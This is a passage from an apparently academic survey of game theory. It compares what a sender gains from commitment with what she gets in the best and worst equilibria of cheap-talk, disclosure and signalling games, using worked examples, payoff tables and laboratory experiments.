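But she can also do much worse, even if the firm is never indifferent between investments. Suppose she announces the fully revealing report but, whenever she interferes, publishes good news if the economy is bad and bad news if it is good. The firm's belief is then 0.7 after good news and 0.3 after bad news, and it strictly prefers the small investment in both cases. Since her message doesn't affect the investment, she has no reason to change what she does when she interferes. She gets 1, the same as if she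 had said nothing.

The same can happen after any report whenever χ is below 3/4. Good news is most convincing when the report is fully revealing, so if interference can spoil that report, it can spoil any other. She can always get 1 by telling the firm nothing, so 1 is her lowest equilibrium payoff.

When credibility is above 3/4, she can protect herself. At 0.8, she can announce a report that gives good news in slightly more than three-quarters of good economies and never in a bad one. After good news, the firm's belief that the economy is good will then be above 3/4 even if she interferes only in bad economies. If the report also groups the remaining good economies with just under three times as many bad ones, she is guaranteed a payoff of almost 1.4.

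| Credibility | Leader's best equilibrium | Leader's worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Just below 0.75 | Almost 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | At least 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | At least 1.475 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Selection therefore matters most at intermediate credibility. Just below 3/4, a leader who can pick the equilibrium gets almost as much as one with full commitment, while a leader who cannot may get nothing from persuasion. Full commitment settles what her messages mean and so rules out babbling. When she may interfere, their meaning depends partly on what the firm expects her to do, and cheap talk's problem of multiple equilibria returns. The steering argument would be most useful to her here, but it is also less convincing, because it bases her power to select on a power to commit that she only partly has.

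Other arguments may still favour her preferred equilibrium. At 0.7, the firm's profit is 0.30 in that equilibrium and 0.25 in the one with perverse interference, so she and the firm both prefer it. The perverse pattern also requires her to publish bad news in good times for no reason. If we assume she tells the truth in a good economy whenever lying gains her nothing, good news after a fully revealing report again leaves the firm's belief at 0.77 or more, and the bad equilibrium disappears. These are reasonable grounds for selecting her favourite, but they rest on shared interests and plain language, which a sender without commitment might also have.

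### When others cannot see the commitment clearly

The firm always sees the announced report, but is unsure whether the bank followed it. In other situations a leader certainly binds herself, but the follower may misread what she has done. (A sender can also undermine her commitment by secretly running extra experiments, which Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show can put the commitment payoff out of reach.)

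Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of misreading eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give an example based on two firms that choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
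|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 4.8, 2.4 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6.4, 3.2 | 3.2, 4.8 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, she produces a lot, he produces little, and she gets 4.8. If he sees nothing, a moderate amount is better for her whatever he does, so both produce a moderate amount and she gets 3.2.

Now suppose that he misreads her choice 1 per cent of the time and is sure she will produce a lot. If he sees a moderate amount, he will assume he misread it and still produce little. She could therefore switch to a moderate amount without affecting his choice and get 6.4 instead of 4.8, so his belief can't be correct. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both produce a moderate amount and he ignores what he sees.

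In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the example, she produces a lot 99 per cent of the time. When he sees a moderate amount, it is equally likely to be her real choice or an error, so he is indifferent and produces little with probability 0.49. That probability makes her indifferent too, and she gets about 4.78.

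A third equilibrium is close to the one where both produce moderate amounts, so the leader gains from her commitment in only one of the three. Van Damme and Hurkens argue for the one where she gains, using a theory of equilibrium selection that combines ideas from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. One could also argue for the equilibrium without randomising, since each player would do strictly worse by deviating from it, whereas the one they favour requires an indifferent follower to randomise in exactly the right proportion. Commitment cannot settle this disagreement, because the leader has bound herself in all three equilibria.

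Later work is similarly divided over how much commitment survives. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise survives a little noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) finds that when the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if he could not observe her at all. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower pay for a more precise signal and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

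Huck and Müller tried their example on 120 economics students in Berlin. Each of three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The number of leaders who used their first move to produce a lot was:

| Chance of misreading | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
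| 10% | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Noise at first discouraged leaders from using their advantage, especially when it was easy to notice, but they used it more with experience. With 1 per cent noise, 18 of the 19 leaders who produced a lot in the last round met a follower who produced little. Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the group without noise changed their choices out of boredom. Players seem able to find the equilibrium that favours the leader even when theory allows others, though in this game the follower's best response to what he sees is usually obvious.

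### Testing credibility in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested partial credibility directly, in a game much like the prosecutor's. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The sender first announces how likely each message will be for each colour. She then learns the colour and can secretly revise her plan, but the receiver's message follows the original announcement with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1.

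The experiment involved 384 students at New York University, who kept the same role for 25 rounds and changed partners each time. In half the sessions, senders could lie about the colour. In the other half, they could only tell the truth or withhold it, which should reverse the effect of commitment. A sender who can neither lie nor commit should reveal everything, because receivers will assume the worst if she stays silent. Commitment lets her hide some of the truth.

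To measure the information sent, Fréchette and colleagues calculate how closely the guesses of a perfectly Bayesian receiver would correlate with the colour of the ball. A value of 0 means that the messages were useless to him, and 1 means that he would always be right. These are averages from the last ten rounds:

| Credibility | Lying possible: predicted | Lying possible: observed | Lying impossible: predicted | Lying impossible: observed |
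|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The changes go in the predicted directions but are smaller than predicted. At full credibility, the two sets of rules should lead to the same result, yet senders gave far more information when they could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment power.

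Many senders understood what commitment was for. When they could lie and credibility was 0.8, their announced plans scored 0.43 on the same measure, while their secret revisions scored 0.02. They promised to report some of the blue balls honestly, then broke that promise when they had the chance to revise.

The experiment is weaker evidence about selection because its design helped players to coordinate. Fréchette and colleagues named the messages after the colours so that players would not have to work out a language. Their predictions also assume that a sender who is indifferent between two plans chooses the one more likely to report a red ball as red. This assumption matters most at credibility levels between 1/2 and 2/3, which they did not test. There, the sender could win two-thirds of the time in her best equilibrium, but perverse revisions like the leader's could support another in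 which she never wins. They did test 0.2, where no equilibrium lets her persuade anyone, and 0.8, where she can announce a plan that such revisions cannot spoil.

Receivers took credibility into account. Fréchette and colleagues calculated the probability a receiver should assign to red after a "red" message if the message had certainly followed the announced plan. At full credibility, receivers guessed red more often when this probability was higher. At a credibility of 0.2, it hardly affected their guesses, so they seem to have realised that the sender had probably changed the message.

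However, the receivers were not perfect Bayesians. Most guessed red once the evidence passed some threshold, but the threshold differed from person to person. In theory, a fully credible sender who can lie should report exactly half the blue balls as "blue", which leaves a receiver who sees "red" indifferent between guessing red and blue. Given how these receivers behaved, Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the sender would have earned more by reporting more than half the blue balls honestly. "Red" messages would then be rarer, but they would also persuade receivers who would not have guessed red on evenly balanced evidence.

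## Measuring what commitment is worth

The value of commitment is the difference between what a sender gets with it and what she would get without it. With full commitment and one receiver, her equilibrium payoff is almost always unique. Without commitment she may have many equilibrium payoffs, so the value of commitment depends on which one we subtract.

Suppose a driver must choose one of ten roads. Only one is open, each is equally likely to be open, and a dispatcher knows which it is. Both get 1 if he takes the open road and 0 otherwise. If she can commit to an experiment that names the open road, he does best to take it, so she gets 1 in every equilibrium. If she can only talk, there is an equilibrium in which he believes her and she gets 1, and a babbling equilibrium in which he ignores her and picks a road himself, so she gets 0.1 on average. Commitment is worth nothing compared with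 the first equilibrium and 0.9 compared with the second.

Three different claims about a sender without commitment are therefore easy to confuse:

- *Some* equilibrium gives her the commitment payoff.
- *Every* equilibrium gives her the commitment payoff.
- *No* equilibrium gives her the commitment payoff.

Only the "some" claim is true for the dispatcher. Kamenica and Lin (2025) observe in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that babbling is always an equilibrium of cheap talk, so the "every" claim fails there unless the sender's best experiment reveals nothing.

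### When cheap talk can match commitment

Kamenica and Lin ask when the sender's favourite cheap-talk equilibrium is as good for her as full commitment, so that commitment has no value by their measure. In games with finitely many states and actions, this is true for almost all preferences exactly when a committed sender does not need to randomise. That is, some optimal experiment is *partitional*, meaning that it always sends the same message in a given state.

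The prosecutor needs commitment because her best investigation is not partitional, since it reports "guilty" for only three-sevenths of innocent defendants. The dispatcher can do without it, as her best experiment names one road in each state.

To see why, suppose a partitional experiment is optimal. For almost all preferences, the receiver then strictly prefers the action he takes after each message, and he would still take it if the sender slightly changed how often each state leads to that message. If in some state she preferred the action that follows a different message, she could commit to sending that message there with a small probability. His responses would stay the same and she would gain, so the experiment could not have been optimal. She therefore never gains by switching messages, and will follow the experiment even without commitment.

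The converse relies on the fact that a cheap-talk sender randomises between two messages only if she is indifferent between their consequences. Kamenica and Lin show that, for almost all preferences, she cannot be indifferent between messages that lead to different actions if the equilibrium gives her the commitment payoff. She could therefore do equally well without randomising.

They apply the theorem to a school that grades students for employers. A fair policy gives the same grade to any two students who are alike in every respect that matters to the school or the employer. If a fair policy is optimal, the school gains nothing by publishing it and binding itself to it, since discretionary grades can work just as well. But discretionary grades work only if employers already read them as the school intends. A new school whose grades employers ignore might gain a great deal from a binding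 policy, even a fair one.

Kamenica and Lin also calculate that, with |A| actions, commitment has no value for at least 1/|A|^|A| of all possible preferences. This lower bound is 1/4 for two actions and 1/27 for three, and the actual share approaches it as the number of states grows. The bound reflects how often the sender can get her favourite action in every state just by recommending it. If preferences are random, each recommended action is also best for the receiver with probability 1/|A|, and he must be willing to follow all |A| recommendations.

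In that quarter of cases, the sender would still do worse by babbling. With two actions, many equally likely states and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, she gets about 2/3 on average if the receiver follows her recommendations and about 1/2 if she babbles. Commitment is therefore worth about 1/6 to her when the alternative is babbling, even though it has "no value" when the alternative is her favourite equilibrium.

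The theorem allows commitment to be valuable even when the sender cannot randomise. If the law forbade the prosecutor to randomise, she would commit to revealing the truth and win convictions in 30 per cent of cases, whereas cheap talk would win her none. Kamenica and Lin also construct games in which commitment is worth a great deal and randomising almost nothing, and others in which the reverse is true.

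### Evidence in place of commitment

In *disclosure games*, unlike in cheap talk, the sender cannot lie. She knows the state, and her message is a set of states that must include the true one, so she can be vague. Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, shows that she can reach her commitment payoff if the receiver chooses between yes and no, she wants a yes, and the state can vary continuously.

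In her version of the prosecutor's game, guilt is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge wants to convict defendants at 0.7 or above. If he knew each defendant's guilt, he would convict 30 per cent of them. In the prosecutor's favourite equilibrium, she says "at least 0.4" whenever that is true. Half of the defendants she says this about are at 0.7 or above, so the judge is just willing to convict the whole group, which is 60 per cent of all defendants.

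This fails when there are only two states, guilty and innocent. To win convictions in 60 per cent of cases, the prosecutor would have to send the message that leads to conviction about some innocent defendants but not others. If she can send it about one innocent defendant, she can send it about all of them, and she would. With many levels of guilt, the evidence prevents this, because she cannot say "at least 0.4" about a defendant at 0.35.

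But there are other equilibria. Titova shows that a group of defendants can be the convicted group in equilibrium if and only if it includes everyone at 0.7 or above and the judge is willing to convict the group as a whole. The conviction rate can therefore be anything from 30 to 60 per cent. At 30 per cent, the judge infers from "at least 0.4" that guilt is below 0.7, reasoning that a prosecutor with a stronger case would have proved it.

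Economists call this pattern of suspicion and full disclosure *unravelling*, and it has been the standard prediction for disclosure games since Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in 1981. Their argument requires a receiver who responds to every small improvement in his beliefs, for example by buying slightly more. A judge who can only convict or acquit doesn't respond this way, so equilibria that are better for the prosecutor survive. Still, the claim that evidence can replace commitment relies on the prosecutor's best equilibrium, although economists have traditionally predicted her worst.

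In a later paper also called *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) extend the analysis to any finite number of actions. The sender gets her commitment payoff in some equilibrium if and only if at least one of her best outcomes under commitment leads to a definite action in each state and gives her at least as much in every state as she would get by proving the truth.

An example from Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, shows how little it may matter whether that claim holds. A seller knows the quality of her product, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer takes the product with an add-on if he expects quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if he expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise nothing. She earns 1 from the bundle and a smaller amount from the product alone. The partitions that they derive give her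 these average profits:

| Profit from the product alone | With commitment | Best equilibrium without | Worst equilibrium without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.613 | 0.609 | 0.400 |

The "some" claim no longer holds in the last row, because no equilibrium gives her the commitment payoff. Under her best commitment plan, she would sell the product alone at qualities from about 0.17 to 0.83, but at a quality of 0.8 she would rather prove the quality and sell the bundle. Her payoff in the best equilibrium is still within 0.004 of the commitment payoff, while in the worst it falls short by more than 0.2.

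The range can be wider still when proving the truth never helps the sender. For example, if a customer proves how much she values a product, a monopolist will charge her exactly that. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives conditions under which, in such settings, any pair of payoffs that some information structure could produce is approximately an equilibrium payoff pair of the disclosure game. The sender's equilibrium payoff can then be close to her commitment payoff, or to the worst payoff that any information structure could give her.

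### Experiments that the receiver cannot see

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender starts out uninformed, runs experiments in private, and chooses which results to disclose. She cannot fake a result, but the receiver doesn't know how many experiments she was able to run, so he cannot tell whether she is hiding any results.

The paper's example is a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A customer adopts it if he thinks it is good with probability at least 3/4, so the seller's commitment payoff is an adoption rate of 2/3. Suppose that after each experiment there is an even chance that she can run another. In the paper's equilibrium, she repeats the same test as often as she can and discloses one favourable result if she gets any. A good product always passes. A bad one passes each test with probability 1/5, and passes at least once with probability 1/3. A favourable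 result therefore raises the customer's belief that the product is good to 3/4, and he adopts two-thirds of the time. A committed seller would use a single test that a bad product passes with probability 1/3. The private test has to be stricter because she can repeat it.

The seller doesn't switch to an easier test, because the customer would treat an unexpected test as bad news. The paper's main theorem allows him to believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, but this freedom also supports a much worse equilibrium, in which she sells nothing. There, he expects her to disclose nothing and takes any disclosure as a sign of a bad product, even a result that proves the product is good.

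The paper also considers a stricter definition of equilibrium, under which he must accept what the evidence proves. In this example, she can then guarantee an adoption rate of 1/2 with a test that reveals the truth. In one equilibrium she gets no more than that, because he dismisses any evidence short of proof. Her lowest equilibrium payoff without commitment is therefore 0 under the weaker definition and 1/2 under the stricter one, though some equilibrium gives her 2/3 under either.

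Dai and colleagues study a similar sender who cares only about the receiver's action, but they let her begin with a public experiment and require his beliefs to fit the evidence. All three claims appear in their results:

- *Every* equilibrium gives her the commitment payoff if the receiver knows how many further experiments she can run. She can run that many uninformative ones and disclose all the results, which proves that she is hiding nothing.
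- *Some* equilibrium gives her the commitment payoff, however unsure he is of the number, if her best experiment never leaves her wishing she could prove the true state. This result assumes that she prefers higher actions and that higher states make them more attractive to him.
- *No* equilibrium gives it to her if her best experiment sometimes does leave her wishing this and he is unsure of the number in certain ways, such as thinking many numbers equally likely.

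The original prosecutor falls under the second heading, because her best investigation already wins a conviction whenever the defendant is guilty. To illustrate the third, suppose a drug works with probability 0.2. A doctor orders three units if he thinks the probability that it works is at least 2/3, two if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and none otherwise. With full commitment, the manufacturer's best trial leads him to put that probability at 1/3 in 60 per cent of cases and at 0 in the rest, so she sells 1.2 units on average.

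If she can run a second trial in private, she will want to find out whether the drug works and publish the result if it does, because that raises the doctor's order from two units to three. When the doctor sees no second trial, he then has reason to suspect that she is hiding a bad result, and may stop ordering two. Dai and colleagues' formula implies that she sells at most 1.0 units on average in any equilibrium if she has a two-thirds chance of being able to run one more trial. The looser definition of equilibrium would still allow 1.2, but only because the doctor could disbelieve proof that the drug works.

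If the doctor has even a small doubt about the number of experiments, there can again be multiple equilibria. When he knows the number, the manufacturer sells 1.2 units in every equilibrium. When he is nearly sure of it but gives some tiny probability to infinitely many other numbers, she still sells almost 1.2 in one equilibrium, but in another she reveals everything at the start and sells 0.6. Dai and colleagues find that existing refinements for disclosure games do little to rule out either kind of equilibrium, and that both kinds still exist when running or disclosing experiments has a small cost.

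### Two ratios

Computer scientists have a ratio for each comparison. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) define the *price of anarchy* as a player's payoff with commitment divided by the payoff in the worst equilibrium without it. Dividing by the payoff in the best equilibrium instead gives the *price of stability*. The player does as well without commitment in some equilibrium if the price of stability is 1, and in every equilibrium if the price of anarchy is 1.

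In their model, a sender wants a receiver to accept, for instance to hire her, and the true state limits which messages she can send. The receiver gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. They find that neither ratio has an upper limit for the sender. Suppose a candidate is suitable with probability 1/4 and can send the same messages whether she is suitable or not. With commitment she gets the job half the time, but without it the employer never hires her, so both ratios are 0.5 divided by zero.

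They also calculate the prices for a receiver who can commit in advance to which evidence he will accept. His price of stability is 1, because his best rule is also an equilibrium when he cannot commit. His price of anarchy is at most 2, since in any equilibrium he is right at least half the time. It is exactly 2 in a hiring example where half the candidates are suitable and could prove it. If no candidate offers proof and the employer hires everyone, he is right half the time when he could always have been right.

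The same calculation for the senders in this section gives:

| Sender | With commitment | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Prosecutor with levels of guilt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Seller earning 0.6 from the product alone | 0.613 | 0.609 | 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| Seller with private tests, if the customer accepts proof | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
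| Candidate who can prove nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

These ratios suit payoffs that are probabilities or profits with a natural zero. Adding a constant to every payoff would change the ratios without changing anyone's behaviour, so differences are often safer. The difference between the sender's commitment payoff and her worst equilibrium payoff has two parts. The first, from her worst equilibrium to her best, is what she would gain from the power to select alone. The second, from her best equilibrium to the commitment payoff, is what commitment would add if she could already select. The first part is the whole difference for the dispatcher and about 98 per cent of it for the seller with the add-on. For the candidate who can prove nothing, the whole difference is due to commitment.

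### Reputation

A sender who cannot bind herself may still be honest because she wants people to believe her in future. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, examine how far this motive can replace commitment. A seller meets a new customer each period and knows whether her current product is good, which it is with probability 1/3. The customer buys if he thinks it is good with probability at least 1/2, and leaves a public review. If the seller could commit, she would praise every good product and half the bad ones, and would sell two-thirds of the time, whereas in a single encounter without commitment she would sell nothing.

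If reviews are always accurate, customers can punish a lie by ignoring what the seller says afterwards, which returns the game to babbling. A lie gains her one sale now but, if the punishment lasts for ever, loses her a third of a sale in each later period. She therefore does at least as well by being honest if she values the next period at least 75 per cent as much as the present one. Her average payoff is then 1/3.

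A patient seller still can't reach 2/3. To praise only half of her bad products, she must be indifferent between praising a bad product and not, so future punishment has to cancel the whole gain from each lie. Best and Quigley prove that, except in special cases, a patient sender can match the commitment payoff only if feedback is perfect and her best experiment is partitional. Imperfect reviews lower the seller's payoff further, because customers sometimes punish her when she has been honest. If reviews are right 90 per cent of the time, her best average payoff falls to about 0.30.

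Changing what customers see can overcome this limit. In one scheme, the seller privately sees the result of a coin toss before describing her product, and the customer sees it only after deciding whether to buy. She praises a bad product only if the coin shows heads, so later customers can check that she followed the rule. With accurate reviews, this gives her the full 2/3. In another scheme, a website shows only a good or bad overall rating and tests her record at times customers cannot predict, which brings her close to 2/3 even if individual reviews are unreliable. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, reports that coarse public summaries can support the Bayesian persuasion outcome without costly punishment.

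However, reputation works only if the players expect the right equilibrium. No matter how patient the seller is, there is another equilibrium in which every customer ignores her in every period and she sells nothing. With accurate reviews and no coin or rating system, her average payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The honest equilibrium depends on the bad one, because the threat of being ignored deters her from lying. Customers must all expect to believe her while her record is clean and to ignore her once it isn't, and her patience alone does not create that expectation.

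Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2023), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, find a similar range when a sender and a single receiver interact over time. Information is costly to produce and to process, and neither player can commit to future actions. Persuasion may collapse completely. If the costs are small enough, there are also equilibria close to every outcome from the sender's best under commitment to full revelation.

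### Commitment as a means of selection

According to the steering argument, a sender's power to select an equilibrium comes from her power to commit. The argument therefore cannot justify assuming her favourite equilibrium in the comparison case, where she cannot commit. Kamenica and Lin avoid this problem because they ask only whether some cheap-talk equilibrium reaches the commitment payoff. But a reader who concludes from such a result that a particular school or seller would gain nothing from commitment is assuming that the sender would get her favourite equilibrium without it.

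Part of the value of commitment may therefore come from selecting among equilibria that were already available. The dispatcher could name the open road without commitment, which only ensures that the driver listens. A device that binds her to the truth is worth nothing to her if she is confident that he will listen anyway, but up to 0.9 if she expects him to ignore her otherwise, even though the best equilibrium without it is just as good.

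## A sender who already knows her type

Most of the payoffs compared so far are averages over everything the sender might learn, which is the natural measure if she chooses before she knows the state. But a worker who decides how long to stay at school usually knows how able she is, and she doesn't care what workers of a different ability get in an equilibrium. If the sender's types rank the equilibria differently, there may be no single equilibrium that is the sender's favourite.

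### Types that disagree

The schooling example from the first section shows the problem. A worker's ability is 1 or 2, and her wage equals her expected ability. Schooling costs her its amount divided by her ability. The share of able workers, which was one half in the first section, is now h.

In the separating equilibrium with the least schooling, only able workers go to school, and they get schooling of 1. Their payoff is 1.5 and the other workers' payoff is 1, whatever h is. There is also a pooling equilibrium in which nobody goes to school and everyone earns 1 + h.

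| Share of able workers | Separating: less able worker | Separating: able worker | Separating: average | Pooling: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

When the share of able workers is 0.8, both types prefer pooling. When it is 0.3, the able worker would lose 0.2 by pooling and the less able one would gain 0.3. The types agree only if at least half of all workers are able.

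An economist could still rank the equilibria by the sender's average payoff. The average wage equals the average ability in every equilibrium, so schooling can only lower that payoff, and pooling without schooling always ranks first. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, object to such rankings. If we multiply all of one type's payoffs by the same positive number, she behaves exactly as before, but the ranking can change. For example, if the share of able workers is 0.3 and we multiply their payoffs by five, the separating equilibrium has a higher average than pooling, 2.95 against 2.86. The gambles a worker accepted before learning her ability would reveal the right scale, but once she knows her ability, none of her choices depend on the scale.

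Steering also becomes harder, because a proposal can reveal the sender's type. Suppose the share is 0.3 and a worker suggests to the employer that they play the pooling equilibrium. An able worker would not want to pool, so the employer has good reason to conclude that this worker is less able and to offer her a wage of 1. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, described this dilemma for a principal who designs rules for others. She can hide what she knows only if her choice of rules does not depend on it, but what she knows may affect which rules she prefers.

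At a share of 0.8, the dilemma disappears. Both types would propose pooling, so the employer learns nothing from the proposal. Yet one of the most widely used refinements rules out the pooling equilibrium, even in what looks like an easy case for sender-favourable selection.

### The Intuitive Criterion

The Intuitive Criterion, which Cho and Kreps introduced in 1987, tests an equilibrium against each message that nobody sends in it. The test has two steps:

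1. Work out the most that each type could get by sending the message, if the receiver responded optimally to whatever belief suited her best. Set aside every type for whom even this is less than her equilibrium payoff.
2. Suppose the receiver gives no weight to the types set aside. If some type would then gain by sending the message, even after the response she likes least, the equilibrium fails.

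In the pooling equilibrium at a share of 0.8, everyone gets 1.8. The employer would never pay more than 2, so a less able worker who chose schooling of 0.3 could get at most 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, which is less than 1.8. An able worker could get 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is more. The employer must therefore conclude that anyone with schooling of 0.3 is able, and pay her 2. Able workers then prefer to get the schooling, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

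The same argument works for any level of schooling between 1 − h and 2(1 − h), so it rules out this equilibrium however rare less able workers are. If one worker in a thousand is less able, pooling would give everyone 1.999, but the criterion leaves only the separating equilibrium, in which able workers get 1.5. If all workers were able, they would each get 2 without any schooling.

Economists often explain the criterion by imagining that a worker who goes to school is telling the employer, "Only an able worker could gain from this, so you should believe that I am able." In that sense the criterion is a theory of steering, but it lets one type steer the employer's response to only one message, while his responses to all other messages stay the same.

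Joseph Stiglitz objected to this feature, and *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* works through his objection in the two-type example. Here the share of able workers is 0.8. If the employer believes that able workers now get schooling of 0.3, he must also believe that workers without schooling are less able, and pay them 1. A less able worker would then also prefer to get the schooling, since a wage of 2 would leave her with 1.7. Once both types go to school, the employer pays 1.8 and an able worker ends up with 1.65, which is less than she got in the pooling equilibrium. She therefore had no reason to make the speech.

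Cho and Kreps reported this objection themselves and conceded that their criterion "is not completely intuitive". One defence is that the criterion concerns a single surprising move. If one worker turns up with schooling of 0.3 while everyone else still expects pooling, the employer has to explain her behaviour, and a less able worker had nothing to gain from it. This seems a fair account of how he might treat the first such worker. It is less convincing as a forecast for a whole labour market, since the other workers and the employer would have time to adjust.

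### Comparing whole equilibria

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, respond to such problems by comparing equilibria with one another. Roughly, one equilibrium *defeats* another if it meets three conditions:

- Some types send a message in it that nobody sends in the other.
- All of these types do at least as well in it, and at least one does better.
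- In the other equilibrium, the receiver's belief after that message does not fit the types who would want to send it.

An *undefeated equilibrium* is one that no other equilibrium defeats.

When the share of able workers is 0.8, there is a pooling equilibrium in which everyone gets schooling of 0.1 and earns 1.8, giving low-ability workers a payoff of 1.7 and able workers 1.75. Nobody gets schooling of 0.1 in the separating equilibrium, and both types do better in the pooling equilibrium, so the employer should read that level of schooling as coming from both. The separating equilibrium is defeated because it depends on his reading it as a sign of low ability. When the share is 0.3, an able worker does better in the separating equilibrium, where she gets schooling of 1, and nobody gets that much schooling in the pooling equilibrium, so the pooling equilibrium is defeated.

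| Share of able workers | Highest average payoff | Intuitive Criterion | Undefeated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Pooling | Separating | Separating |
| 0.8 | Pooling | Separating | Pooling |

The undefeated outcome is the one the able worker prefers. When she prefers to separate, a less able worker cannot sustain the pooling equilibrium, because its wage of 1 + h depends on able workers staying in the pool.

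With three types, the comparison may not select a single equilibrium. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* takes an example from Mailath and colleagues in which 35 per cent of workers have ability 1, 20 per cent have ability 2 and 45 per cent have ability 3. In one undefeated equilibrium, nobody goes to school and everyone gets 2.1. In another, the two abler types get schooling of about 1.69 and earn 2.69, and the payoffs, from least to most able, are 1, 1.85 and 2.13.

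*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* proposes a further test that leaves only the equilibrium with schooling. If the ablest workers leave the pool, the employer will pay just 1.36 to a worker without schooling. A worker of ability 2 preferred the pool when the ablest were in it, but now she gets 1.85 by following them and 1.36 by staying. The paper proves that, in a broad class of games like this one, the test always selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type. Its justification is that the sender moves first, so the receiver should expect her to pick what she likes.

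This gives "the sender's favourite" a definite meaning again, but that equilibrium may now be bad for her on average. In the example, the selected equilibrium raises the ablest workers' payoff by 0.03 but lowers the average payoff from 2.1 to 1.68. A worker who could choose the equilibrium before learning her ability would choose the other one.

### The informed principal

A principal who designs the rules can avoid Myerson's dilemma in a way an ordinary sender cannot, by proposing rules that leave the revealing choice until later. Suppose every worker, whatever her ability, proposes the same menu: schooling of 1 for a wage of 2, or no schooling for a wage of 1. The employer learns nothing from the proposal, and a worker reveals her ability only when she chooses from the menu after he has accepted it. Economists call this the *inscrutability principle*. It lets them assume that all types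 of principal propose the same mechanism, but it does not determine which one.

Myerson answers with a theory of which mechanisms the principal's types could reasonably block. The *neutral optima* are the smallest possible set of mechanisms that remain unblocked, and he shows that this set is never empty. A mechanism is *safe* if it would still work if the others knew the principal's type, and *undominated* if no other mechanism is better for some of her types and worse for none. Any mechanism that is both safe and undominated is a neutral optimum. The menu above is safe because the employer breaks even on each option. At a share of 0.3 it is also undominated, but at 0.8 pooling dominates it.

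Mylovanov and Tröger explicitly apply the steering argument to this setting. They say that treating the principal as just another sender would neglect "the mechanism-design doctrine according to which the principal can select an equilibrium". They argue that it would be implausible for her to offer one mechanism when another gives each of her types a higher payoff.

Their solution starts from the *neologism*, a new proposal that comes with a believable claim about who is making it. The receiver rules out types who would lose from the proposal and keeps the relative likelihood of those who would gain. At a share of 0.8, no feasible mechanism is immune to every neologism. Able workers could break the pooling equilibrium by proposing schooling of 0.3, as before, and both types could break the separating equilibrium by proposing to pool.

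Mylovanov and Tröger therefore relax the test. They allow a mechanism if it gives each type at least as much as some limit of immune payoffs, even if no mechanism could deliver those payoffs. At a share of 0.8, payoffs of 1.6 for the less able worker and slightly more than 1.8 for the able one would be immune. No contract can provide them, but they approach a limit of 1.6 and 1.8. Pooling gives both types 1.8, so it passes. In the job-market example, this rule again selects whichever of separating and pooling the able worker prefers.

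The disagreement between types arises here because the employer cares directly about what the worker knows. It can disappear if the principal's secret concerns only her own preferences, such as what a seller could earn by keeping her goods. Mylovanov and Tröger report that if money also enters payoffs additively, every mechanism their rule selects is best for the principal on average.

### A prosecutor who knows the truth

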